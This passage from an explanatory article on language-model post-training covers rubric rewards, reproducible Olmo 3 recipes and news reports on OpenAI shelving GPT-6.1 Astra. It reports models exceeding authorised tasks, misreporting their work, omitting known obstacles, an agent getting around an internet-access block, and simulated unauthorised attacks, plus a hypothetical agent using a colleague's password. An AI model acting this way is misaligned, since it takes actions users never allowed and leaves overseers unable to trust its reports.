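For the story about a bear, a rubric could give a weight of 2 each to going to the beach, making friends with a seal and returning home, and 4 to a memorable ending. A dull story that covers the plot would earn 6/10, while a lively one in which the bear never gets home would earn 8/10. A single overall score could produce the same ranking, but the rubric shows which criteria each story failed.

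Rubrics bring the two aims closer because they turn part of an open-ended request into something like a task with a reference answer. Researchers at Scale AI used them in 2025 to train models on medical and scientific questions, where experts can say what a good answer must contain. Rubrics help less with the memorable ending, which still requires taste. A model can satisfy a rubric without fulfilling the request, as the Tülu model did with the flower shop's prices. Someone also has to choose the weights, and with equal weights on all four criteria, the two stories would tie.

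### Documented recipes and guesses about closed models

Because Ai2 published Olmo 3's data and settings, other researchers can repeat its training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting which data a model was trained on in post-training, repeated them for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. It ran supervised fine-tuning for two epochs, DPO for one, and reinforcement learning for 450 steps, each on Ai2's dataset for that stage. For reinforcement learning, it counted a prompt as training data only if at least one of the model's responses had a nonzero advantage. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so a detection method would have little to find.

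Published information doesn't allow a comparable account of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about a page to data and training, and more than 20 to tests of alignment. It has one section called "Alignment Values Training" and another on obeying restrictions, so OpenAI treats these as separate subjects, but the headings don't reveal the datasets, the rewards or the order of the stages. It is reasonable to guess that closed models combine supervised examples, preferences and verifiable rewards, as the published pipelines do, but the proportions are unknown.

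The same caution applies to a well-known recent model that became more capable without becoming more obedient. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that it misreported what it had done in some tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

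The model was also better at complex tasks than its predecessor. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits.

For example, an agent asked to update a spreadsheet might find that the file is locked. Giving up would be lazy, and finding a colleague's password to finish the job would be overreaching. The user wants the agent to ask who can unlock the file. But a reward that checks only the finished spreadsheet would favour using the password, because asking leaves the cells unchanged.

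That could be what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and Digital Trends reported that the company still planned to investigate the cause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which suggests that the problem didn't begin with version 6.1.

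Later releases had mixed results. In October, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, which it described as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. But the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.
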